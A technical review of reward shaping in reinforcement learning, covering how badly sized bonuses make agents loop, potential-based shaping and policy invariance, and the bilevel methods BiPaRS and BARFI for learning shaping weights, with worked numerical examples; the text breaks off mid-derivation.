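# Learning where and how strongly to apply a designer's shaping rewards

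## Shaping rewards and how they mislead a learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to the task's own so that the agent learns faster. For example, a designer might reward the agent for getting closer to a door or keeping a pole upright. If the extra rewards are wrong for the task, the agent may become very good at the wrong thing. Since 2020, a line of methods has addressed this problem by learning how strongly to apply the extra rewards in each state, using the task's own reward to measure whether they help.

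Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent picks an action a in the current state s. The environment then gives a reward r and moves to a new state s', with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of its discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

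Some algorithms learn a table or network of Q-values, where Q(s,a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Others give the policy adjustable parameters θ and follow the policy gradient, the derivative of the expected return J with respect to θ:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s,a) ]

Here Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. In practice the agent tries actions, observes the returns, and shifts probability towards those with higher returns.

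Both kinds of algorithm struggle when the reward is sparse, meaning zero for most states and actions. Sparse rewards are the easiest to write correctly (1 at the goal, 0 everywhere else), but an agent that has never reached the goal has seen only zeros. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a small grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Agents succeeded in 2.3% of their last hundred episodes with the sparse reward alone, and in all of them with bonuses that a person had designed and tuned.

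Shaping can be very useful. In its usual, additive form, the agent trains on r + f, where r is the true reward and f is the shaping reward. But the designer still judges the finished policy on r alone, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Problems arise from the difference between these two objectives.

### How a bonus goes wrong

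Suppose an agent in a corridor earns a reward of 10 for reaching the goal at the far end, which ends the episode. The designer worries that the agent will never get there, so adds a bonus of 5 each time it enters the halfway cell. If γ is 0.9 and the agent stands on the halfway cell, four moves from the goal, walking to the goal gives a discounted return of 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3. Stepping off the cell and back on forever earns 5 on every second move, for a return of 5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 23.7. An agent that shuttles back and forth has therefore correctly learned the best policy for the reward the designer wrote. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) used a grid with the same flaw as a test in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, with rewards of 50 for the centre and 100 for the goal.

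The best-known real case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Extra reward for progress towards the goal led the agent to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward over and over. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a football example, in which the accumulated reward for touching the ball exceeds the reward for scoring.

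This error is still easy to make. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write the shaping for the key-and-door task, one version gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned as much as a goal reward of 1. The agent walked in circles, collecting shaping reward, and solved the task about 5% of the time. Giving a bonus only once per episode removes the incentive to loop, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can still change which route the agent prefers. In the corridor, a single bonus placed down a side passage could still lead the agent into a pointless detour.

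Misleading shaping can also slow learning without causing an obvious loop. In another of the same grid worlds, which has four connected rooms, agents reached the goal in 27.2% of their final episodes without shaping and in 17.7% with the hand-designed bonuses. In a third, where the agent has to get past lava, the language model's first attempt at shaping cut success from 64.4% to 38.2%, although results there varied a lot between training runs.

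Shaping rewards are hard to design partly because a designer may know what matters in a task but not how much to reward it. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the shooting game Doom. A designer would want to reward picking up items and penalise losing health or ammunition, but wouldn't know how large each reward or penalty should be. The usual remedy is to try many versions.

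### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules out profitable loops altogether. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. The shaping reward for a move from s to s' is then the discounted change in potential:

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

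The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state, and it pays when it leaves. Adding up the shaping along any path of T steps, with each term discounted as usual, gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change, a property called policy invariance. In terms of Q-values, the optimal value of every action in state s drops by Φ(s), so the best action stays the same.

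The corridor shows this cancellation. If the halfway cell has a potential of 5 and every other cell has a potential of 0, stepping off the halfway cell gives a shaping reward of −5, and stepping back on gives only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Starting from that cell, an agent that steps off and on forever collects a discounted shaping total of exactly −5. An agent that walks to the goal also gets −5 for leaving the cell, and then earns its 7.3. Their returns therefore differ by 7.3, the same as under the true reward alone.

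The condition that the potential be zero in final states is easy to break by accident. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that it also applies to the last state of an episode cut off after a fixed number of steps. If the potential is not zero there, a leftover term biases the total reward and can change which policy is best.

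*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other form of shaping, apart from rescaling the rewards, may make a worse policy optimal if the designer knows nothing about the environment's dynamics.

### Why a bad potential still does harm

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which an agent does not yet have during training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that are still learning. Both use Q-learning, the standard algorithm for learning Q-values, which moves Q(s,a) a fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(s',a') after each step. One receives potential-based shaping, while the other receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values in every state s. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates, so their Q-values always differ by Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every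 action in a state, the usual rules for choosing actions give each action the same probability in both learners.

A potential is a first guess at the values of states, and experience gradually overwrites it. A bad guess can take a very long time to overwrite. Wiewiora cites earlier results that, in goal-finding tasks, an agent whose Q-values start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily and, in the extreme, steer exploration away from the useful part of the state space, without changing the set of optimal policies.

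Even an ideal potential can fail if the agent's Q-values start too high or too low. On a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal value of each state as the potential, which made the shaped reward zero for every optimal action and negative for the rest. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 learned fast, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. With a start at 1, every action turns out worse than its initial estimate, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. With a start at −1, a poor action tried early can look like an improvement, so the agent keeps repeating it. Discounting can also turn the shaping reward for a step in the right direction into a small penalty. If γ is 0.95, moving from a state with potential 10 to one with potential 10.5 yields 0.95 × 10.5 − 10 = −0.025.

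Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping does not change the expected policy gradient, but can make individual gradient estimates noisier. Because the shaping rewards telescope, their sum from any moment on is minus the potential of the current state, whichever action the agent takes. A term that is equal for all actions does not change the expected gradient. In the basic policy-gradient method, which learns from complete sampled returns, a potential therefore affects only the noise in the gradient estimates.

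Policy invariance thus guarantees only where learning ends up if it continues long enough, so a designer with a fixed training budget has reason to want a stronger guarantee.

### Two actions and one weight

We can compare the remedies on a task small enough to solve by hand. It has one state, and the episode ends after one decision. Action A earns a true reward of 1 and action B earns 0, but the designer wrongly believes B is a good choice and gives it a shaping reward of 2.

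| | True reward r | Shaping reward f | r + f | r + zf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Action B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2z |

The policy has a single parameter θ and picks A with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its true return is p, but under plain addition, training maximizes p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p, which grows as p shrinks. The gradient with respect to θ is −p(1 − p). Starting from θ = 0, where p = 0.50, one gradient step of size 1 lowers p to about 0.44. Further steps drive p towards zero, so the agent eventually picks B almost always.

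If we multiply the shaping reward by a shaping weight z, the training return becomes p + 2z(1 − p) and its gradient becomes p(1 − p)(1 − 2z). The agent moves towards A whenever z is below 0.5. At z = 0 it learns as it would from the true reward. At z = 0.49 it still moves towards A, but fifty times more slowly, so a weight can favour the better action and still make learning slow. At z = −1 the agent learns three times as fast as with no shaping, because the negative weight turns the shaping reward for the other action into a penalty.

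A potential over states cannot express a preference for B here, because both actions leave the same state and end the episode, so both would receive the same −Φ(s). A potential over actions can, but *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must then add the potential Φ(s,a) back to its learned Q-values before it chooses. With a potential of 0 for A and 2 for B, and Q-values that start at zero, A begins with a score of 0 and B with 2. If each update closes a tenth of the gap to the observed reward, every try of B cuts B's score by a tenth. Even an agent that already had the correct score of 1 for A would have to try B seven times before it preferred A. An agent that always took the action with the higher score would never try A, since B's score stays above zero. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in principle, but whether the agent ever finds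 it depends on how much it explores.

Choosing z well is a second learning problem, with policy training nested inside it. The inner loop trains the policy on r + zf, and the outer loop adjusts z so that the resulting policy earns more true reward. A designer could set z by hand for one state and two actions. With thousands of states, the designer would have to know where the shaping reward is wrong, and could then have written a better one. Hu and colleagues adjust z by following the gradient of the true return. Other methods use a second learner, a schedule that fades out all shaping, or a single constraint on the policy as a whole.

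## Learning a weight for every state by following the true reward

In the corridor task, a bonus of 5 for entering the halfway cell led the agent to step on and off that cell forever. The bonus encouraged the agent to move toward the goal but was too large. A shaping weight of 0.3 would cut it to 1.5. Looping would then earn a discounted total of about 7.1, slightly less than the 7.3 for walking to the goal. The agent would still get some reward for reaching the halfway cell.

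In 2020, Hu and colleagues introduced BiPaRS (bilevel optimization of parameterized reward shaping) for errors like this one, where the advice is sound but the number attached to it is wrong. Earlier work mostly studied how to produce shaping rewards and then applied them in full, errors included. Dropping the shaping rewards would also lose the sound part of the advice. The true reward is available throughout training, so an algorithm can use it to measure whether the advice helps and adjust how much of it to use. It can make this adjustment separately for each state and action, which is useful because a rule that holds in one part of a task may fail in another.

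The weights can also be negative. One reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper pointed out that a shaping reward that penalises every correct action still identifies the correct actions and only needs its sign flipped. The same reviewer thought the method was most promising for advice that is roughly right, since a designer can turn off advice that is obviously bad. A researcher could write a rough shaping reward in a few minutes and let the algorithm correct it. Hu and colleagues add that designers could use the learned weights to see which of their rewards were poor.

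The idea of judging a reward by what its learner achieves predates Hu and colleagues' work. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) defined the optimal reward function as the one whose learner scores best on a separate measure of fitness, and searched a space of reward functions for it. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) replaced the search with gradient steps for agents that plan by looking ahead. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the gradient approach to agents that learn a policy, and improved results on most of the games and simulated robots tested. A follow-up, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), trained rewards to maximise the true return over an agent's lifetime of many episodes. In all of these papers the algorithm produces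 the extra reward itself, whereas Hu and colleagues start from a reward that a designer has already written and learn only what to multiply it by.

### The bilevel problem

The agent trains on the modified reward

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_φ(s,a) f(s,a)

where φ stands for the adjustable parameters of the weight function z, a small neural network in the experiments. If the designer supplies several shaping rewards, the network outputs a weight for each. Hu and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 method that learned one weight per shaping reward and required the weights to add up to one, so that it could never reject all the advice at once. BiPaRS has no such requirement. Its weights start near 1, which means that the agent begins with ordinary additive shaping.

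In some of the experiments the weights are unbounded, so the modified reward can take any value wherever f is not zero. Where f is zero, the weight has no effect. The designer's advice then determines where the reward can change and its initial value, and the outer loop determines the rest. In other experiments, Hu and colleagues kept the weights between −1 and 1, so the agent could use the advice in full, in reverse or anywhere in between, but could not amplify it.

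The learning problem has two levels:

maximise over φ: J(φ) = the expected true return of the policy π_θ

where θ maximises the expected return under r + z_φ f

The weights never choose an action themselves. They get credit only for the true return of the policy they help to produce.

In practice, the algorithm alternates between the two levels. It runs the current policy, computes the modified rewards and updates θ. Then it runs the new policy, records the true rewards and updates φ. Each round uses two batches of experience, and the algorithm keeps two sets of value estimates, one for the modified reward and one for the true reward.

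### The derivative that training hides

To update φ, the algorithm needs the gradient of the true return with respect to φ. Hu and colleagues prove that it is

∇_φ J = E[ ∇_φ log π_θ(a|s) · Q(s,a) ]

where Q is the Q-value of the current policy under the true reward. This is the policy gradient theorem with φ in place of θ, and the proof is similar. The value of a state is the average of its Q-values, weighted by the probability of each action. A small change in φ changes those probabilities, and it also changes the Q-values. But the true reward for an action does not depend on φ, so a Q-value can change only through the value of the next state. Applying the same argument to the next state, and the one after it, leaves a sum of changes in action probabilities, each multiplied by a Q-value. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the policy changes smoothly with φ.

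The difficulty is ∇_φ log π_θ(a|s), because φ appears nowhere in the policy. The policy network takes in a state and uses θ to produce action probabilities. The weights influenced θ only through training, so by the chain rule

∇_φ log π_θ(a|s) = ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) · dθ/dφ

The first factor is easy to compute. The second, dθ/dφ, describes how slightly different weights would have changed the trained parameters. Estimating it by trial would take a new training run for every parameter in φ, and random variation between runs could easily hide the effect.

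An exact formula exists for when the inner loop has converged. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* that it requires the second derivatives of the training return, which take a lot of computation to estimate from sampled experience. It also requires a single best policy for each setting of the weights, but reinforcement learning problems often have several.

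In the task with two actions, an agent that trains to the end always picks A, the better action, if z is below 0.5 and always picks B if z is above 0.5. Its true return is therefore 1 below 0.5 and 0 above it, and the derivative is zero on both sides. At exactly 0.5 the actions tie under the modified reward, so every policy is equally good under that reward and the true return could be anything from 0 to 1.

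Zeng and colleagues avoid this by adding a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the inner loop, which makes the best policy unique and lets it change gradually with the weights. With a bonus of strength τ, the trained agent in this task picks A with probability sigmoid((1 − 2z)/τ), which changes smoothly with z rather than in a step. Hu and colleagues instead approximate the missing derivative during training, in three ways.

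### Explicit mapping

The cheapest of their algorithms makes φ appear in the policy by feeding the shaping weights to the policy network along with the state. The policy becomes π_θ(a|s,z), and the chain rule gives

∇_φ J ≈ E[ ∇_z log π_θ(a|s,z) · ∇_φ z_φ(s) · Q(s,a) ]

Here z_φ(s) is the weight for state s, or a list with one weight per action. Hu and colleagues argue that adding the weights to the input leaves the agent with an equivalent task, because any fixed weight function always gives the same weights for the same state. If φ has m parameters, the computation needed for the gradient grows in proportion to m (O(m)), and the method needs no derivatives of the training process.

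The formula leaves out the effect of training. It measures how the current network's output would change if its weight input changed, with θ held fixed. The outer loop needs a measure of how θ would change if the agent trained with a different weight, and the two measures can have opposite signs.

For example, in the two-action task, suppose the agent picks A with probability sigmoid(θ + κz), where κ controls how it responds to the weight z. Both parameters start at 0, and the agent takes one gradient step of size 1. With z = 1, training lowers both θ and κ to −0.25. Because κ is negative, the formula gives a derivative of about −0.06, and the outer loop correctly lowers the weight. With z = 0.25, the advice is too weak to reverse the agent's preference, so training raises κ to about 0.03. The derivative is then about 0.008, and the outer loop raises the weight on bad advice.

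This happens because the agent has trained with only one value of z, so the network has no data on how to respond to a different weight. In a larger task the weights vary between states and over time, so the network may learn a sensible response, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Another of the paper's reviewers singled out explicit mapping as somewhat ad hoc.

### The one-step meta-gradient

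Hu and colleagues' second algorithm differentiates through the latest policy update. Suppose the agent updates θ with a batch of N samples. Write gᵢ for ∇_θ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ), the direction in parameter space that makes the action in sample i more likely, and Q̃ᵢ for that action's estimated return under the modified reward. With learning rate α, the update is

θ' = θ + α Σᵢ gᵢ Q̃ᵢ

The algorithm treats the old θ as a constant, so φ affects θ' only through Q̃ᵢ. That return is a discounted sum of true rewards and weighted shaping rewards along the path that starts with sample i, and only the shaping part depends on φ. The derivative is therefore

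dθ'/dφ ≈ α Σᵢ gᵢ Σₜ γᵗ f(sᵢᵗ,aᵢᵗ) ∇_φ z_φ(sᵢᵗ,aᵢᵗ)

where sᵢᵗ and aᵢᵗ are the state and action t steps along that path. To get the gradient for the outer loop, the algorithm multiplies this by G, the policy gradient of the true return at the updated policy:

∇_φ J ≈ α Σᵢ (G · gᵢ) Σₜ γᵗ f(sᵢᵗ,aᵢᵗ) ∇_φ z_φ(sᵢᵗ,aᵢᵗ)

The dot product G · gᵢ is positive if making action aᵢ more likely would raise the true return, and negative if doing so would lower the return. When a positive shaping reward follows an action, the algorithm raises the weight on that shaping reward if the action was good by the true reward, and lowers the weight if the action was bad. It does the opposite for a negative shaping reward.

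Taking the dot products first also saves a lot of computation. If the policy has n parameters, the full table of derivatives dθ'/dφ has n × m entries, and building it from N samples takes O(Nnm) operations. Each dot product is a single number, which the algorithm multiplies by a list of m derivatives, so the total falls to O(N(n + m)).

In 2018, Zheng and colleagues used the same chain rule to learn a whole reward function. They reused the first batch of experience instead of collecting a second, and corrected for its having come from the old policy.

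We can now work through one round for the task with two actions, starting from θ = 0, z = 1 and a step size of 1. At this point p, the probability of picking A, is 0.5. The gradient of the training return is p(1 − p)(1 − 2z), which is −0.25, so

θ' = 0 + 0.25 × (1 − 2z) = −0.25

and p falls to sigmoid(−0.25), about 0.438. From the same expression, dθ'/dz = −0.5. The true return is simply p, and its derivative with respect to θ' is p(1 − p) at the new policy, or 0.438 × 0.562 = 0.246. Multiplying the two gives

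dJ/dz = 0.246 × (−0.5) ≈ −0.123

A higher weight would have made the agent worse, so the outer loop lowers z. With an outer step size of 1, z drops to 0.877.

That is still above 0.5, so the agent's next update is also in the wrong direction. If both loops continue, the weight first falls below 0.5 in the fifth round, by which time p has dropped to 0.34. After ten rounds p is back at 0.50. An agent trained on the true reward alone for the same ten steps would have reached 0.87. So even with exact gradients, bad advice sets the agent back while the weight is being learned.

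The one-step method also treats θ as a constant, which leaves out how earlier weights shaped the policy, and it evaluates the current weights by the effect of a single update. For example, a shaping reward might teach an agent to pick up a key before it has learned to open doors. The true return may not improve until many updates later, so the one-step derivative can be close to zero even though the shaping reward is useful.

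Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *One Step at a Time*, measured this short-sightedness in a related problem, where the outer loop tuned settings such as the discount rate while an agent learned to play Snake. The average final return over three training runs was 67 with fixed settings, 85 when the outer loop looked one update ahead and 114 when it looked three ahead. The return fell to 86 at ten updates, because each added update made the estimated derivative noisier. The standard deviation of the ten-step estimate was more than twenty times that of the one-step estimate. Giving distant updates less influence than near ones kept the return at 115 with much less noise.

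The horizon may also need to be very long to remove the bias. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and Liao (2018) tuned the learning rates of ordinary neural networks by looking ahead 100 steps and still got rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude.

### Why the weight does not stop at zero

In the task with two actions, the best-known way to deal with the bad advice would be to switch it off by setting z to 0. But the outer loop has no reason to stop there. For a step size of 1, the one-step derivative is

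dJ/dz = −2 p(1 − p) p'(1 − p')

where p and p' are the probabilities of A before and after the update. Both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the derivative is negative for every value of z. Starting each time from θ = 0 gives the following values:

| Weight z | θ after one step | p after one step | dJ/dz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.438 | −0.123 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.125 |
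| 0 | 0.25 | 0.562 | −0.123 |
| −1 | 0.75 | 0.679 | −0.109 |
| −5 | 2.75 | 0.940 | −0.028 |

The derivative is as large at z = 0 as at z = 1. In the ten-round run, the weight was 0.005 after nine rounds and −0.118 after ten. If the weights are limited to between −1 and 1, z keeps falling until it reaches −1. Without a limit, its fall slows only once the agent picks A almost every time and there is little left to gain.

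In this task the outer loop should continue, because inverting the advice speeds up learning. It would also continue with good advice. If the shaping reward were on A, the derivative would always be positive and the weight would climb past 1.

The algorithm doesn't necessarily settle on ignoring bad advice, because the objective rewards any weight that makes the next policy better. A weight of exactly zero is best only if using the advice in either direction would hurt. A designer who wants the algorithm to switch advice off, and never invert it, has to add something to the objective, such as a lower limit of zero on the weight. Without such a limit, the algorithm can invert even good advice if noise gives the estimated derivative the wrong sign.

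If the inner loop runs to the end, zero is no longer even a halfway mark, because every weight below 0.5 leads to the same policy and the same true return. So z = 0.49, z = 0 and z = −1 are equally good solutions to the bilevel problem. They differ only in how quickly the agent learns that policy, which the problem as written does not include.

### The incremental meta-gradient

Hu and colleagues' third algorithm keeps track of how the weights have influenced the policy over all the updates so far. It stores the derivative dθ/dφ as a table h with n rows and m columns, which starts at zero. After each policy update it computes

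h' = (I + α Σᵢ Q̃ᵢ ∇_θ gᵢ) h + α Σᵢ gᵢ ∇_φ Q̃ᵢ

where I is the identity matrix. The last term is the one-step derivative from before. The first term carries the old influence forward, adjusted for the fact that a different θ would also have led to a different update.

Suppose the worked example continues for a second policy step, with the weight at 1 for both steps. The exact derivative of the true return after two steps is about −0.230, because the bad advice has now hurt the agent twice. The one-step method accounts for only the second step and gives −0.116, about half the true effect. For a large batch, the incremental formula gives −0.188, which is closer but still too small in magnitude.

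The remaining error arises because the formula treats the sampled actions as fixed. A different weight in the first step would have produced a different policy, which would have chosen A and B in different proportions in the second step. Leaving out the second-order term, α Σᵢ Q̃ᵢ ∇_θ gᵢ, gives −0.233, which happens to be closer to the true value in this example than the full formula's result. Subtracting the state's average value from each return has the same effect here, because the second-order term then averages to zero. This is a common way to reduce noise, and Hu and colleagues also used it in their experiments.

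In real training, the weights also change from round to round. The table adds up their effects as if the weights had stayed fixed, so it is an approximation even without sampling error. Although the table includes effects from past rounds, the method still evaluates the weights by the current policy's return and does not account for later updates.

The second-order term also requires a lot of computation, because it involves a matrix of second derivatives for every sample. Hu and colleagues give the method's total complexity as O(Nn³), where n is the number of policy parameters. A policy network with 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 8 units and 2 outputs, about the size they used for balancing a pole, has 130 parameters, so n³ is about 2 million. With 10,000 parameters, still small by current standards, n³ is a trillion. They suggest approximating the second derivatives from first derivatives,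 using a smaller policy or dropping the term. For their largest task, a simulated humanoid, they shrank the policy network and dropped the term.

It is unclear which of the three algorithms a designer should use. A third reviewer complained that the paper gave little insight into why or when one would beat another, and that results varied too much between tasks for experiments to settle the question.

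Some later methods avoid the derivative. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same two levels but sets the reward's parameters by evolutionary search. It also scores each policy on validation environments separate from the training environments, so the outer loop favours rewards whose policies carry over to new conditions.

### The dispute over policy invariance

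The reviewers liked the idea, and the conference's summary of the reviews concluded that Hu and colleagues' experiments clearly showed the method working as intended. But one reviewer opposed publication to the end, mainly because of policy invariance, which potential-based shaping guarantees. The reviewer wrote that BiPaRS keeps the true optimum only "indirectly", through an outer loop whose guarantee holds in the limit and only if learning goes well enough.

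If the weight network can output zero everywhere and both loops of the bilevel problem find their true maximum, the final policy is optimal for the true reward. This is because setting every weight to zero gives back the true reward, and the outer loop cannot do better than the best policy for that reward. (Ties, as at z = 0.5 in the task with two actions, have to be broken in favour of the true reward.) The reviewer accepted this argument but was not much reassured by it. Training a deep network by reinforcement learning is already hard, and BiPaRS adds a second optimization problem. If the outer loop stops too early, the agent may be left with a reward whose best policy is wrong.

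In their reply, Hu and colleagues argued that when neural networks approximate the policy and its values, using the shaping rewards to learn a good policy seems more important than keeping the policy invariant. The reviewer called this "rather debatable", reasoning that designers carefully match the true reward to their goals and so have good reason to want a guarantee that shaping will not change what is optimal. The reviewer thought that a good policy learned without that guarantee was due more to luck. A second reviewer thought the paper very good but still found the lack of invariance problematic.

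Hu and colleagues have a point, since policy invariance does not guarantee fast learning. On a fixed training budget, a method that detects harmful shaping rewards and reduces their weights could easily do better. But the argument applies to BiPaRS as well. Function approximation makes it uncertain that an agent will reach the optimum that a potential preserves, and just as uncertain that an outer loop, working from noisy estimates of an approximate derivative, will find the right weights. The reply therefore does not show that the outer loop is a reliable substitute for invariance.

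Later theoretical results cover different algorithms. Zeng and colleagues, who list reward shaping among their applications, proved in 2026 that their method for bilevel reinforcement learning converges to a stationary point, a setting at which the outer gradient is zero. The method needs no second derivatives, and the proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can start in any state. Their bound on the number of samples grows as ε⁻¹⁰, where ε is the tolerated error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 1,024. If the bonus for randomness is permanent, the bound grows only as ε⁻³, and halving the error multiplies it by 8, but the method then solves a slightly different problem.

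A stationary point can also be bad. In the task with two actions and no bonus for randomness, z = 1 is stationary because an agent that trains to the end always picks B, even if z changes slightly. The proof therefore doesn't show that the final policy is the one the true reward favours, which is what the reviewer asked for.

Starting BiPaRS with a safe shaping reward doesn't give a designer that assurance either. In the corridor with a potential of 5 on the halfway cell, the shaping reward is −5 for stepping off the cell and +4.5 for stepping back on. If both moves have equal weights, the agent never gains by looping. But if the outer loop learns a weight of 0.5 for stepping off and 1 for stepping on, each round trip gives −2.5 and then +4.5 one step later, for a discounted gain of 1.55. Looping forever is then worth about 8.2, while leaving for the goal is worth 7.3 − 2.5 = 4.8. The agent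 therefore loops, because the unequal weights undo the cancellation that made the potential safe.

The loop would disappear if the algorithm learned a multiplier for the potential instead of for the reward. For example, halving the potential of the halfway cell halves both the penalty for leaving and the reward for returning, and the result is still a potential. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review recommends this general approach, which lets the algorithm learn from any source of information but restricts it to forms of shaping that preserve the optimum. Of the reviewed methods that adapt an added shaping reward, none both chose its shaping by measured return and preserved the exact optimum. Bahrpeyma stresses that this finding covers only the methods reviewed and that nothing proves the combination impossible.

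## Learning the blend of rewards from a finished policy

The one-step meta-gradient adjusts a weight according to its effect on the next policy update, so it undervalues shaping that takes many updates to help. In 2023, Gupta and colleagues proposed BARFI (behavior alignment reward function's implicit optimization), which evaluates a reward by the policy it produces once training has settled. BARFI trains the agent on one blend of rewards until the policy nearly stops changing, measures that policy's true return, and estimates how a slightly different blend would have changed that return.

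The blend has more freedom than the one in BiPaRS:

r̃(s,a) = φ₁(s,a) + φ₂(s) r(s,a) + φ₃(s) f(s,a)

Here φ₃(s) is the shaping weight. The factor φ₂(s) rescales the true reward during training, although the outer loop still measures the unscaled true return. The term φ₁(s,a) is a new reward that the algorithm creates, so it can give feedback where both r and f are zero.

Gupta and colleagues used simpler versions in their experiments. On the three smaller tasks, φ₁ depended only on the state. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the outer loop learned two numbers, a constant reward and one shaping weight for all states. Even in the general form, the shaping weight φ₃(s) does not depend on the action. If a designer's advice is right about one action and wrong about another in the same state, it scales both pieces of advice by the same factor, whereas the weights z(s,a) in BiPaRS can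 scale them differently.

### The penalty on a high discount rate

BARFI also learns the discount rate that the inner loop applies, written γ̂ here. The outer loop solves

maximise over φ and γ̂: J(θ*(φ,γ̂)) − λγ̂

where θ*(φ,γ̂) stands for the policy parameters at which the inner loop settles, J is their true return, and λ sets the size of a penalty on γ̂.

Many blends lead to equally good policies, including one that ignores the shaping and leaves the agent with its sparse reward. Gupta and colleagues added the penalty so that the outer loop would prefer blends that are easy to learn from. A low discount rate is a good test of this because an agent with a low γ̂ gives later rewards almost no weight, so if it still earns a high true return, its immediate rewards must already favour good actions. Penalizing sparse rewards instead would not work, since a reward of −1 in every state except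 the goal is dense but does not indicate where the goal is.

In the earlier corridor example, the agent is on the halfway cell, four moves from the goal. If γ̂ is 0 and the only reward is at the goal, the agent can learn only the final move. But if the learned reward for each move equals its optimal Q-value under the true reward and the original discount rate of 0.9, stepping forward gives a reward of 7.3 and stepping back gives 5.9. The agent then walks to the goal even though it considers only the reward for its current move.

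The penalty can also reduce the true return. In MountainCar, where a car must rock its way out of a valley, Gupta and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the top and set λ to 0.25. Under the objective as written, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time with γ̂ = 0 scores 0.80, while one that always succeeds with γ̂ = 0.99 scores 0.75. The risk was much smaller in their grid world, where the reward for reaching the goal was 100 and λ was 4.

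### The implicit gradient

The outer loop needs to know how θ* would move if the blend changed. BARFI gets this from the fact that training has stopped. Write Δ(θ,φ) for the direction in which the inner loop would next move the policy parameters. At the point where it settles,

Δ(θ*,φ) = 0

This must hold for every blend, so if φ changes a little, θ* has to move by just enough to bring Δ back to zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to φ gives

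B − K · dθ*/dφ = 0, and so dθ*/dφ = K⁻¹B

where B = ∂Δ/∂φ and K = −∂Δ/∂θ, both at θ*. A weight hanging on a spring behaves in a similar way. B is the extra force that a change in the blend puts on the parameters, K is the stiffness that holds them in place, and the displacement is the force divided by the stiffness. With many parameters K is a matrix, so the division becomes a matrix inverse.

The last step is the chain rule. If G is the policy gradient of the true return at θ*, then

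dJ/dφ = G K⁻¹ B

This gradient, called the implicit gradient, depends only on the point where training ended, so the algorithm doesn't have to store the earlier updates. Gupta and colleagues also tried a version, BARFI unrolled, that differentiates through every inner update. It works even if the inner loop hasn't converged, but its memory use and computing time grow with the number of updates, and they don't recommend it.

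### The two-action task, trained to the end

In the two-action task, an agent that trains to the end switches abruptly from action A, the better one, to action B as z passes 0.5, so the derivative of the true return is zero almost everywhere. Gupta and colleagues point out the general problem that a small change in the reward often leaves the best policy unchanged. They suggest adding to the inner loop either a penalty on large policy parameters or a bonus for randomness.

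With a penalty of 0.05θ², the inner loop maximises

p + 2z(1 − p) − 0.05θ²

and settles where

p(1 − p)(1 − 2z) − 0.1θ = 0

At z = 1, the solution is θ ≈ −1.50, which gives p ≈ 0.18. The three parts of the implicit gradient are now single numbers. G is p(1 − p), or about 0.150, B is −2p(1 − p), or about −0.299, and K is about 0.195. So dθ*/dz is about −1.5, and

dJ/dz ≈ 0.150 × (−0.299) / 0.195 ≈ −0.23

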